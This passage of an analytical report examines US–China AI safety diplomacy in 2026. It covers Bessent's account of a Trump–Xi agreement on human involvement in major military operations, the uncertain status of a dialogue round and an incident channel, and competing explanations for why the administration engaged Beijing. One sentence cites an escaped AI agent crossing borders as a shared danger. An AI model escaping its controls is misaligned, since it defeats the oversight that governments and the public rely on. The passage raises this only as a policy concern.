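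On 20 November, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. A "major" operation could mean an invasion or a single missile strike, and a person who merely approves a plan that software wrote is arguably "involved".

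The evidence for the agreement is also weaker because it comes from a television interview with one official. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. Without an agreed text, either country could later deny having accepted a particular limit.

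### Whether the November exchange took place

UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. Public accounts do not show whether the officials met that day. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which would loosely satisfy the promise to exchange views, but a conversation between leaders is a poor substitute for specialists working out how to handle an incident.

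The incident channel's status is equally uncertain. On 13 November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether it was operating, and Daily Sabah expected the leaders to settle the details in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the channel was open. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

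### Why the administration chose Beijing

Distrust of multilateral bodies explains much of the record, including the Trump administration's opposition to the UN panel and Trump's repeated attacks on "globalist" regulation. It does not explain why the administration signed the New Delhi declaration or stayed in the institutes' network. Nothing the administration accepted let an outside body direct or judge American policy. Distrust also does not explain why the administration wanted to talk to China in particular, since it could have avoided multilateral bodies by talking to nobody.

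Competition with China explains why the talks have produced no limits on development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, under a rule the Treasury helped write. Bessent, who leads the safety dialogue, also argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Rivalry can also be a reason to talk, because China is the country most likely to build models as dangerous as America's and the one whose mistaken retaliation would do the most harm. But rivalry does not fully explain the change in the US position in 2026, since the two countries were competing just as openly when Vance spoke in Paris.

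The third possibility is that officials came to believe there were a few dangers the United States could not manage alone. Bessent's list fits this explanation well. An escaped agent can cross a border in seconds, and American safeguards on biological knowledge are of limited use if a Chinese model with public weights provides the same help. By contrast, each country can deal with discrimination by a hiring program under its own laws. The timing also fits, because the May agreement followed Mythos and the September agreement followed the attack on Hugging Face.

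This explanation is the best guide to what the two governments discuss, but the administration has not applied it consistently. Bengio's report covers nearly the same dangers as Bessent's list, yet the United States withdrew its support for the report. Developers outside the United States and China also publish capable models, so an agreement between the two governments addresses only part of the problem. And because the talks began inside a trade negotiation, they may have appealed to both presidents partly because each needed an achievement to announce while the tariff dispute remained unsettled.
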